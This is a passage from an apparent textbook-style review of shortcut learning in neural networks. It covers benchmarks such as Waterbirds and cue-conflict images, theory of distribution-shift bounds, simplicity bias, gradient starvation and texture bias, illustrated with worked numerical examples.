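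Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds benchmark to study such failures. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a dataset of bird species, and pasted them onto scenes from another dataset, Places. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how the benchmark was made. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, half of each type appear on water and half on land.

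Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks had to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In MultiNLI, the sentence dataset described earlier, negative words help predict contradiction.

| Dataset | Unintended predictor | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
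| Waterbirds | Background | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Negative words | Entailments with negation, 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. They had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones from the same group. On Waterbirds, the network's worst-group accuracy was 60%. A rule based only on the background would score zero, so the network made some use of the bird. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit every picture, its average accuracy was still 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, close to the background rule's zero.

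The averages are for test data with the same mix of groups as the training data, so they hide most of the loss. In more recent work, Gourabathina and colleagues found the same kind of gap. With standard training, they measured an average accuracy of 84.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on Waterbirds, and 88.6% and 41.7% on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Their lower average on Waterbirds may be partly due to a different weighting of the groups.

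Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. Gourabathina and colleagues consider training methods that target the worst group. They prove that any population with several groups includes at least one whose omission leads to one of two results: either ordinary training would have met the method's goal just as well, or the method can produce a model that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group does worse.

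### Cross-dataset scores and the difficulty of the test

Waterbirds is artificial, so its creators know exactly what shifted. When different people have collected the datasets, the difference between P and Q is usually unknown, but one can still train on one dataset and test on another. Torralba and Efros did this with the six datasets introduced earlier. On each dataset, they trained one classifier to find pictures containing cars and another to find pictures containing people, each with 500 positives and 2,000 negatives. They tested each classifier on all six datasets, using 50 positives and 1,000 negatives per test, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The scores are average precision, and guessing would score about 5.

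| Training dataset | Car, same dataset | Car, mean of other five | Person, same dataset | Person, mean of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 20.7 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| Caltech101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 99.6 | 25.0 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 78.4 | 29.8 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 43.7 | 23.4 |

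For cars, the mean score fell by about half, from 53.4 on the home dataset to 27.5 on the others. Torralba and Efros note that a drop of this size would move the then winner of the PASCAL competition to near the bottom. They found the result surprising because most of the datasets drew their pictures from the same source, the internet.

Two easy datasets, Caltech101 and MSRC, explain why the person classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet scored higher on average on other datasets than on their own, despite the mismatch. The ImageNet classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech101 and 61.0 on MSRC, but it averaged 10.6 on the other three datasets, about half the 20.7 it scored on ImageNet. The PASCAL classifier averaged 12.2 on SUN09, LabelMe and ImageNet, also well below the 20.7 it scored on PASCAL.

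A change in score from one test set to another combines the effect of bias with a difference in difficulty. To separate them, we can hold the test set fixed and change the training set, so that every classifier is tested on the same pictures. For people, classifiers trained on the other five datasets averaged 13.2 on PASCAL and 13.1 on ImageNet, compared with 20.7 in both cases for the classifier trained on data from the same dataset as the test set. For both cars and people, training on data from the same dataset gave a higher score than the average for the other five training sets on all six test sets.

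This comparison still does not measure bias alone, since some training sets are more informative than others. There are also cases where a classifier trained on a different dataset does better than one trained on the dataset being tested. On ImageNet's images of people, for example, the classifier trained on Caltech101 scored 22.5, slightly higher than the one trained on ImageNet.

Khosla and colleagues compared classifiers trained on car pictures from four datasets. Classifiers trained separately on each dataset had a mean average precision of 0.743 on the matching test sets. A single classifier trained on all four datasets had a mean of 0.699, although its training data included everything used to train the separate classifiers. Adding pictures from the other datasets had moved the training distribution away from each test set.

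Even a careful attempt to draw new data from the same distribution can produce a harder test. Researchers built ImageNet-V2, a new test set for ImageNet, by closely following the original collection procedure. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on it than on the original test set, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. On a similar replication of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, accuracy fell by 3% to 15%.

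One possible explanation was that models had adapted to the old test sets through repeated use. In that case, further gains on the old tests should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones, but they did not. The researchers instead attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures in the new tests, which resulted from small details of how people had selected and cleaned the data. The drop shows how sensitive accuracy is to those details, but it does not by itself show that the classifiers relied on unintended predictors.

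### An upper limit on the error in use

A mathematical bound makes the connection between mismatch and error more precise. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For any classifier f in a chosen family of classifiers:

error of f under Q ≤ error of f under P + d(P, Q) + λ

The divergence d(P, Q) measures the shift in inputs that classifiers in the family can detect. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors under P and Q for the best joint classifier, the one in the family that makes this sum smallest. In practice, the training examples give an estimate of the error under P, and versions of the bound for finite samples add a margin for the uncertainty.

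In the cow and camel example with the background reversed, suppose the family contains every rule based on the two cues. The shape and background rules disagree on 14% of pictures under P and 86% under Q, and no pair of rules shows a larger difference, so d = 0.72. The best joint classifier uses shape and is wrong 10% of the time under each distribution, so λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. For the background rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.97, and the true error is 0.95. For the shape rule, the true error is 0.10, but the bound is 0.10 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 1.02, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

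The bound limits the error in use but does not predict it. Since d and λ are the same for every classifier in the family, the bound differs between classifiers only through their error under P. The background rule therefore has the smaller bound here, even though its error in use is far higher.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee a low error either. Suppose a network keeps only the background of each picture, "grass" or "sand". Half the pictures show grass and half show sand under both P and Q, so d = 0. But when the correlation between background and label reverses, any rule that works under P fails under Q, and λ = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled pictures, but to estimate λ they need correct labels for pictures from use. Without those labels, they can use the bound only by assuming that some classifier in the family does well under both P and Q.

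### Whether the held-out score predicts accuracy under shift

In the cow and camel example, the wrong rule scores higher on the held-out test. If the shape rule were also right 95% of the time, the two rules would have the same held-out score, and P would give no reason to choose one over the other. But when the background correlation reverses, the shape rule would still score 95%, while the background rule would score 5%.

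In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained copies of the same network that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines such things as the network's initial settings. The copies had nearly equal held-out scores, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or medical images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer who looked only at the held-out scores could not have chosen between them.

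Other studies suggested that held-out accuracy is a fairly good guide to which models will do better under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many models on original and shifted test sets. When they plotted each model's two accuracies against each other, on axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. Models with higher held-out accuracy tended to be more accurate under shift too, even if all of them lost accuracy. The replication of ImageNet had shown a similar pattern.

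WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, made it easier to study shifts that arise in practice. Its Camelyon task is to recognise tumours in tissue slides from hospitals that did not supply the training slides. Its CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments that mention different demographic groups. These shifts need different measures, so *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, where the proportions of known groups change. FMoW, another WILDS task, combines a change over time with differences between regions, so the paper reports accuracy for the worst group in the later data.

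Unintended predictors may be common even when models with better held-out accuracy nearly always do better under shift, because the benchmarks may not expose them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that the straight-line relationship between the two accuracies disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks audited in the paper still show this relationship, which suggests that the correlations in them have not changed enough to test for the problem. In the cow and camel example, if the background indicates the right animal in 92% of the new pictures, the background rule is still more accurate than the shape rule, by 92% to 90%, even though it fails on every picture in the other 8%.

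*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such failures inside existing benchmarks. The researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation program to search for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse.

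In one experiment, models trained on four public collections of chest X-rays were tested on a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on held-out X-rays from the training collections and their accuracy on the whole fifth collection was +0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 X-rays, about 77% of the fifth collection, the correlation was −0.60. The size of such subsets varied widely between datasets. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise sketches, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained only about 6% of the sketches.

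A search for negative correlations can find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to choose the subset and others to measure the correlation. The negative correlation on the X-rays persisted, though it was weaker, when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models misclassified most often showed almost no correlation, so the general difficulty of the examples does not explain the negative correlation.

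For most datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues could not identify the features responsible for the reversal, and automatically generated descriptions of the selected images were inconsistent. Their selection shows that an average can hide a large group of examples on which the ranking of models reverses, but not that any hospital will receive mainly patients from that group. They acknowledge the alternative view that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps across the whole shifted set. That is reasonable if the shifted set matches Q, the distribution on which the model is intended to be used, but models that rely on the correlation may still do worse on patients in the subset.

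Models with better held-out scores can be less accurate under shift for reasons other than spurious features. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) find that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift negatively correlated.

Developers who lack labels for the data a model receives in use might try to predict its accuracy from the new inputs and the model's outputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested such methods and found that they failed on datasets whose groups had strong spurious correlations. When the researchers grouped the pictures in PACS by the object shown, without such correlations, the methods no longer failed, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the object.

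The cow and camel example shows how such a method can fail. Suppose the method uses the classifier's average confidence as its prediction of accuracy. The classifier is 99.4% confident when the cues agree and 68% confident when they disagree, whether or not the background correlation has reversed. After the reversal, the method therefore predicts an accuracy of about 72%, but the actual accuracy is 5%.

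## Why training settles on the unintended predictor

In the cow and camel example, the background rule was the best rule under P because the animal's shape predicted the label correctly only 90% of the time. In most real photographs, the animal determines the label, so a network that recognised it would be no more accurate if it also used the grass. Yet even then, networks often rely on the unintended predictor. The statistics of the training data therefore can't fully explain the choice, and the rest of the explanation must lie in how training searches for a rule.

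### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it.

To vary one without the other, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the intended feature. Each number tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The two numbers then enter a 100-dimensional input x along random directions w_s and w_c:

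x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Raising the amplification α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input but doesn't change how often its sign matches the label. Hermann and colleagues compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the two hidden numbers. They defined shortcut bias as how much more the network's answers follow the shortcut than the optimal classifier's do, on a scale from −1 to 1.

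The intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally accurate but had a higher amplification, the networks relied on it more than on the intended feature. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the amplified shortcut. Linear models had almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

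The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The colour of each shape was a feature, and the feature's availability was the number of pixels the shape covered. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely so much on backgrounds, which fill much of a photograph, as well as on the objects in front of them. On Waterbirds, ResNet-18 was far more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

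### The first gradient step

A small calculation shows how size can outweigh reliability. Suppose a linear model has the output f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the label y is +1 or −1. The intended feature x₁ has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label. The unintended predictor x₂ has size 3 and has the right sign 90% of the time. Training minimises the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf)), also called cross-entropy, by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With learning rate η, each step adds to each weight wⱼ

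η × average of y xⱼ / (1 + e^(yf))

The fraction 1 / (1 + e^(yf)) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. If both weights start at zero, this probability starts at ½ for every example.

| | Intended feature | Unintended predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Average of y xⱼ | 1 | 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 |
| Weight after one step | 0.5η | 1.2η |
| Contribution to the output | 0.5η | 3 × 1.2η = 3.6η |

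The weights grow in the ratio 1 to 2.4, but their contributions to the output grow in the ratio 1 to 7.2, because a larger feature makes its own weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight in the output. On a bias-conflicting example, the contributions have opposite signs and sum to −3.1η, so after one step the model misclassifies every such example.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a similar result for networks wide enough to behave like a linear model during training. Suppose a fraction α of the examples have a spurious feature that agrees with the label. If the strength of the spurious feature times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the intended one, the network's average output is at first right for the majority and wrong for the bias-conflicting minority. They don't define "strength", but if it means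 squared size, the example above gives 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 against 1. They also tracked a larger network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds pictures of landbirds on land, and found that its response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

The linear model eventually recovers. Once the unintended predictor fits the other 90% of the examples, the bias-conflicting ones have the largest errors, which increase the weight on the intended feature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the intended feature contributes more than the unintended one after roughly 100 steps, and from then on the model classifies every example correctly. This is consistent with the finding that trained linear models have little shortcut bias. The first step explains why training picks up the unintended predictor early, but not why a network would still depend on it at the end.

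### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple predictive features even when more complex ones predict as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if its decision boundary, the line that separates one label from the other, needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature, with all positive examples on one side and all negative examples on the other, needs one piece. A "five-slab" feature, where positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, needs four.

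Shah and colleagues trained a network on a dataset with 50 features, each sufficient to predict every label. One feature was linear and the other 49 were more complex five-slab features. To find out which features the network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's ranking score from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once left the score at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a network of 2,000 hidden units.

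When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the more complex five-slab features and reached 100% accuracy. Too little data or too small a network therefore can't explain why the networks ignored the five-slab features when the linear feature was present.

An image version of the experiment placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to learn from the vehicles alone.

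In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, did so every time. Six networks of different sizes still relied on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. A search over learning rate, batch size and two other training settings didn't improve accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also prove that simplicity bias occurs in a restricted case. The data have one linear feature, one three-band feature and many dimensions of random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Training changes only the first layer of weights, which start small and random. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example classified correctly by a large enough margin. The number of examples must grow at least as fast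 as the square of the dimension d, and d must be large compared with the square root of the number of hidden units. Then, after a fixed number of steps, the network almost certainly has a very low test error and puts roughly √d times as much weight on the linear feature as on the three-band one.

These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had shown the effect on partly synthetic data because features are easier to define there. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied more natural pictures, including tissue slides, textiles and ground surfaces, in which fine patterns matter more than outlines. Networks got most of their accuracy from a few low-frequency components, the parts of a picture that change slowly across it,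 such as shading. Removing some of these components from both the training and test pictures raised test accuracy by up to 10%, compared with 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. The gain suggests that the finer patterns were already better predictors. But removing slow changes in brightness also makes the pictures more uniform, which could itself make training easier.

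### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent can stop a network from learning a second feature because each example's influence on a step is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 when yf = 0 but about 0.0067 when yf = 5, so an example that the unintended predictor already classifies correctly and confidently has about 1/75 of the influence it had at the start. If nearly all examples reach that state, little gradient remains for learning the intended feature.

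*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". It considers a class in which one feature appears in every example and another only in some, and shows that the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Gradient Starvation* with points in a plane and a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units. At first, no straight line separated the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training didn't restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser or a different architecture. At least in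 this example, the usual methods against overfitting were not enough to prevent starvation.

Starvation is most severe when the unintended predictor has no exceptions. In the linear example above, the 10% of bias-conflicting examples kept influencing training because the unintended predictor misclassified them, and the model recovered. A network that can memorise such exceptions can reduce their loss without learning the intended predictor.

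### The preference for wide margins

Earlier researchers proved that when a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the separating boundary farthest from its nearest training example. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this preference for wide margins causes models to rely on shortcuts. They show that in a linear task where the stable feature fully determines the label, so the shortcut adds no information, the widest-margin solution still depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature.

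In the linear example above, the widest margin comes from the intended feature alone, since any weight on the unintended predictor brings the bias-conflicting examples closer to the boundary. The result changes if each example also has details that the model can memorise. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 10 of them bias-conflicting, and each of the 100 has a detail of size 10 that no other example shares, like the scratch on the cow photograph. The table compares the widest-margin solutions with and without the unintended predictor, scaled so that the nearest training examples have yf = 1.

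| Widest-margin classifier | Contribution of intended feature | Contribution of unintended predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the unintended predictor | 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 |
| With all features | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.83 |

The second classifier gets all 100 training examples right because it memorises private details to correct the ten exceptions. A new bias-conflicting example has a private detail the model has never seen, so only the two shared features affect its score. The score is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the model predicts the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern on Waterbirds, where networks fitted nearly all the rare training examples but often failed on new ones.

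This model has more weights than examples, but Puli and colleagues find that the preference for wide margins can cause the problem even without this excess capacity. They propose loss functions that encourage the same margin on every example instead of the widest possible one, and report that these losses reduce shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks.

### A spurious feature in the XOR task

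*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case that the linear examples don't cover, in which the network must build the intended feature from several parts of the input. Each input consists of d numbers that are either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

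The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network that trains both layers on the logistic loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch of examples at each step. The starting weights and learning rate must be small, and the batches and hidden layer large, in ways that depend on d. Most importantly, q must shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, so the spurious correlation becomes almost perfect. After enough training to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent, the network gets nearly all examples right when that feature agrees with the label and nearly all wrong when it doesn't.

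The proof follows the weights through training. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow, but from much smaller values. Once the majority of examples have wide margins, the spurious weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights almost stop growing. This last phase is gradient starvation, which the proof establishes for a nonlinear network.

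The outcome can differ if q stays constant. In simulations with 100 input numbers, XOR remained suppressed when 10% of the examples were exceptions, but with enough exceptions some hidden units learned it after about 500 steps. Other units still represented the spurious feature. This separation supports the assumption behind last-layer retraining, a remedy described in a later section.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a growth rate for the XOR feature in an idealised network with one hidden unit:

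2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

The rate is about 0.40 for q = 10%, 0.091 for q = 1% and 0.014 for q = 0.1%. Cutting the share of exceptions from 10% to 0.1% slows the intended feature's growth nearly 30-fold. The formula is only a guide, since it describes one unit and leaves out the effect of the growing XOR feature on the margins.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

Very wide networks allow a more general analysis, because under common assumptions their weights barely move during training. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) then describes how much a training step on example x′ changes the output for x. This kernel has eigenfunctions, which are independent patterns over the inputs, each with an eigenvalue κ. Under squared-error loss, the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues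 first.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate these patterns for a linear network. They assume that the data form round clusters and that examples with the shortcut belong to much larger clusters than the bias-conflicting ones. For clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, a cluster with a share π of the examples and its centre at distance m from the origin has

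eigenvalue κ = s² + πm²

weight in the trained network = πm / (s² + πm²)

where s² is the average spread of examples around their centres. The formula for the trained weight assumes squared-error loss and labels that almost perfectly separate the clusters. The following values are for a cluster with 95% of the examples and another with 5%, both at distance 1.

| Spread s² | Eigenvalue, large cluster | Eigenvalue, small cluster | Trained weight, large cluster | Trained weight, small cluster |
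|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the large one 16 times faster but ends with similar weights on both. When they are spread out, the difference in speed is smaller, but the large cluster ends with about ten times the weight. Learning a feature first is therefore a separate effect from depending on it after training. Lim and colleagues limit their conclusions to clusters at similar distances from the origin, because increasing the distance raises the eigenvalue but can reduce the final weight.

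The researchers also measured how closely labels matched the leading patterns of a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel on Waterbirds and the face dataset CelebA. Labels based on the shortcut matched better than the true labels did. Because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, the network's agreement with those labels was expected, but this choice did not guarantee that the labels would match the kernel.

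Hermann and colleagues use the same kernel to explain their experiments. Their theorems cover wide two-layer networks and assume that examples vary little around the centre of each class. For ReLU networks, they also replace the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation. Under these assumptions, a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product of amplification a and average strength μ has more influence, and μ increases with predictivity. Their formula implies that a feature that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's.

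### Data, loss or architecture

These researchers disagree about what causes shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues attribute it to the loss and the way gradient descent minimises it. Hermann and colleagues call it a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures. Lim and colleagues trace it to imbalanced data, and hold that the bias comes from learning the label itself.

The data must play some part, since a network gains nothing in training from a feature that doesn't predict the label. The XOR results also show that the share of exceptions can determine whether the network learns the intended rule. But Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time even though other features were always right, so the data alone don't determine which feature a network relies on.

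The logistic loss can't be the only cause either. Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for the hinge loss, and Lim and colleagues find the same dependence on large clusters with squared error. Lim and colleagues also examine a penalty on the size of the network's output, which limits how far training can widen the margins. As this penalty becomes infinitely strong, the logistic solution approaches the squared-error one, which still favours the shortcut, so margin maximisation can't be the sole cause. The improvements that Puli and colleagues report are consistent with this, because a moderate penalty can help even if an infinitely strong one leaves some bias.

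Nonlinearity seems to strengthen the bias without being necessary for it. Hermann and colleagues changed only the activation function, keeping the data and starting weights fixed, and found more bias in nonlinear networks, which is good evidence that nonlinearity contributes. Yet Puli and colleagues and Lim and colleagues find shortcuts in linear models too. The findings probably differ because the studies make different assumptions. The inputs in Hermann and colleagues' main experiments contain only the two features, with no other detail to memorise, and their theorems assume little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues show that this variation makes a trained linear network depend more on the larger cluster.

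Most plausibly, the data supply the predictor, and the loss, the architecture and the predictor's size in the input determine how much the network depends on it.

### Simplicity bias also helps networks generalise

Networks may need simplicity bias to learn at all, which is a serious objection to treating it as a defect. Suppose each input consists of ten yes-or-no properties, so that 1,024 different inputs are possible. If 500 of them are in the training set, 2^524 rules fit all the training labels. For any input outside the training set, exactly half of those rules give yes and half give no, so a learner with no preference among them could only guess. Large networks can fit even random labels, so their success on new data needs an explanation, and several researchers have proposed that training favours simple functions. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang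 and colleagues, 2021) says that learning low-complexity functions first may be at the core of why networks generalise.

Shah and colleagues accept that simplicity bias may prevent overfitting, but argue that earlier work considered only cases in which all the predictive features were simple. They illustrate the trade-off with a classifier that distinguishes white swans from bears. Colour is a simple feature that works for almost all pictures but fails on polar bears, which a classifier could handle by using the more complex feature of shape. A preference for simple features would help if colour were the intended feature and the pictures also contained a complicated pattern that predicted the label by accident.

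Training needs some preference among rules, but the present one need not be the best available. The loss functions of Puli and colleagues, for example, replace the preference for the widest margin with one for equal margins. This change helps only if the new preference suits the intended feature, and the training data alone may not show whether it does.

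## Texture as a predictor

Texture is a repeated local surface pattern, such as fur or elephant skin, not the outline of an object or the arrangement of its parts. It often predicts the label well in photographs. For example, nearly every photographed elephant has elephant skin. Researchers disagree about how much image networks rely on texture.

### Why texture is easy to use

Networks favour features that cover more pixels, as the previous section described, and an elephant's skin covers far more of a photograph than its outline does. Texture also repeats, so it survives cropping. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) describes the usual practice of training on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A crop that small may cut off most of the outline but still show plenty of skin. Simplicity bias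 would also tend to favour texture, because a convolutional network's small filters can respond to it directly, whereas recognising an outline requires later layers to combine distant parts of the picture.

Brendel and Bethge provided early evidence that small patches are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. They modified ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, to create a bag-of-local-features network, or BagNet, which evaluates small patches separately and adds up the evidence, ignoring how the patches are arranged. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the top-5 accuracy of BagNets, which is how often the right label is among a network's five best guesses out of 1,000 possible labels. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet scored 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each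 covering less than 0.2% of the picture, it scored 70.0%.

An ordinary network might not use this local information in the same way. The information also includes more than texture, since a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or part of a wheel.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks follow shape or texture by making cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects were often many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study classified every one of these pictures correctly, so a strange answer to a combined image could not be due to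 a source picture that the network failed to recognise.

The researchers combined object photographs with texture pictures using style transfer, which describes a picture by a neural network's responses to it. The responses at each location capture the picture's layout, and the correlations between responses across the whole picture capture its texture, regardless of where things are. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout matches the object photograph's and its correlations match the texture picture's.

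In a well-known example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and a patch of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It classified an image combining the cat's shape with the elephant skin's texture as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

The full experiment used 1,280 combined pictures, of which 1,200 had conflicting cues. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories and calculated

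shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and there can be many. When Hermann and colleagues tested their own ResNet-50 on the pictures, its answer matched the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time, which gives a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1 ≈ 19.5%. Its answer matched neither on the remaining 40% of the pictures.

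To test whether the preference came from the training data, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each picture redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the label in these pictures, but the overall shapes mostly remain. After training on them, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy on this dataset, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50, which confirms that the stylised pictures contain little useful local information.

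Features learned from stylised pictures also seemed to transfer better. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 16.4% on stylised pictures, while one trained on stylised pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary ones. However, the second network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which may account for some of its advantage.

### Cropping, blurring and the training objective

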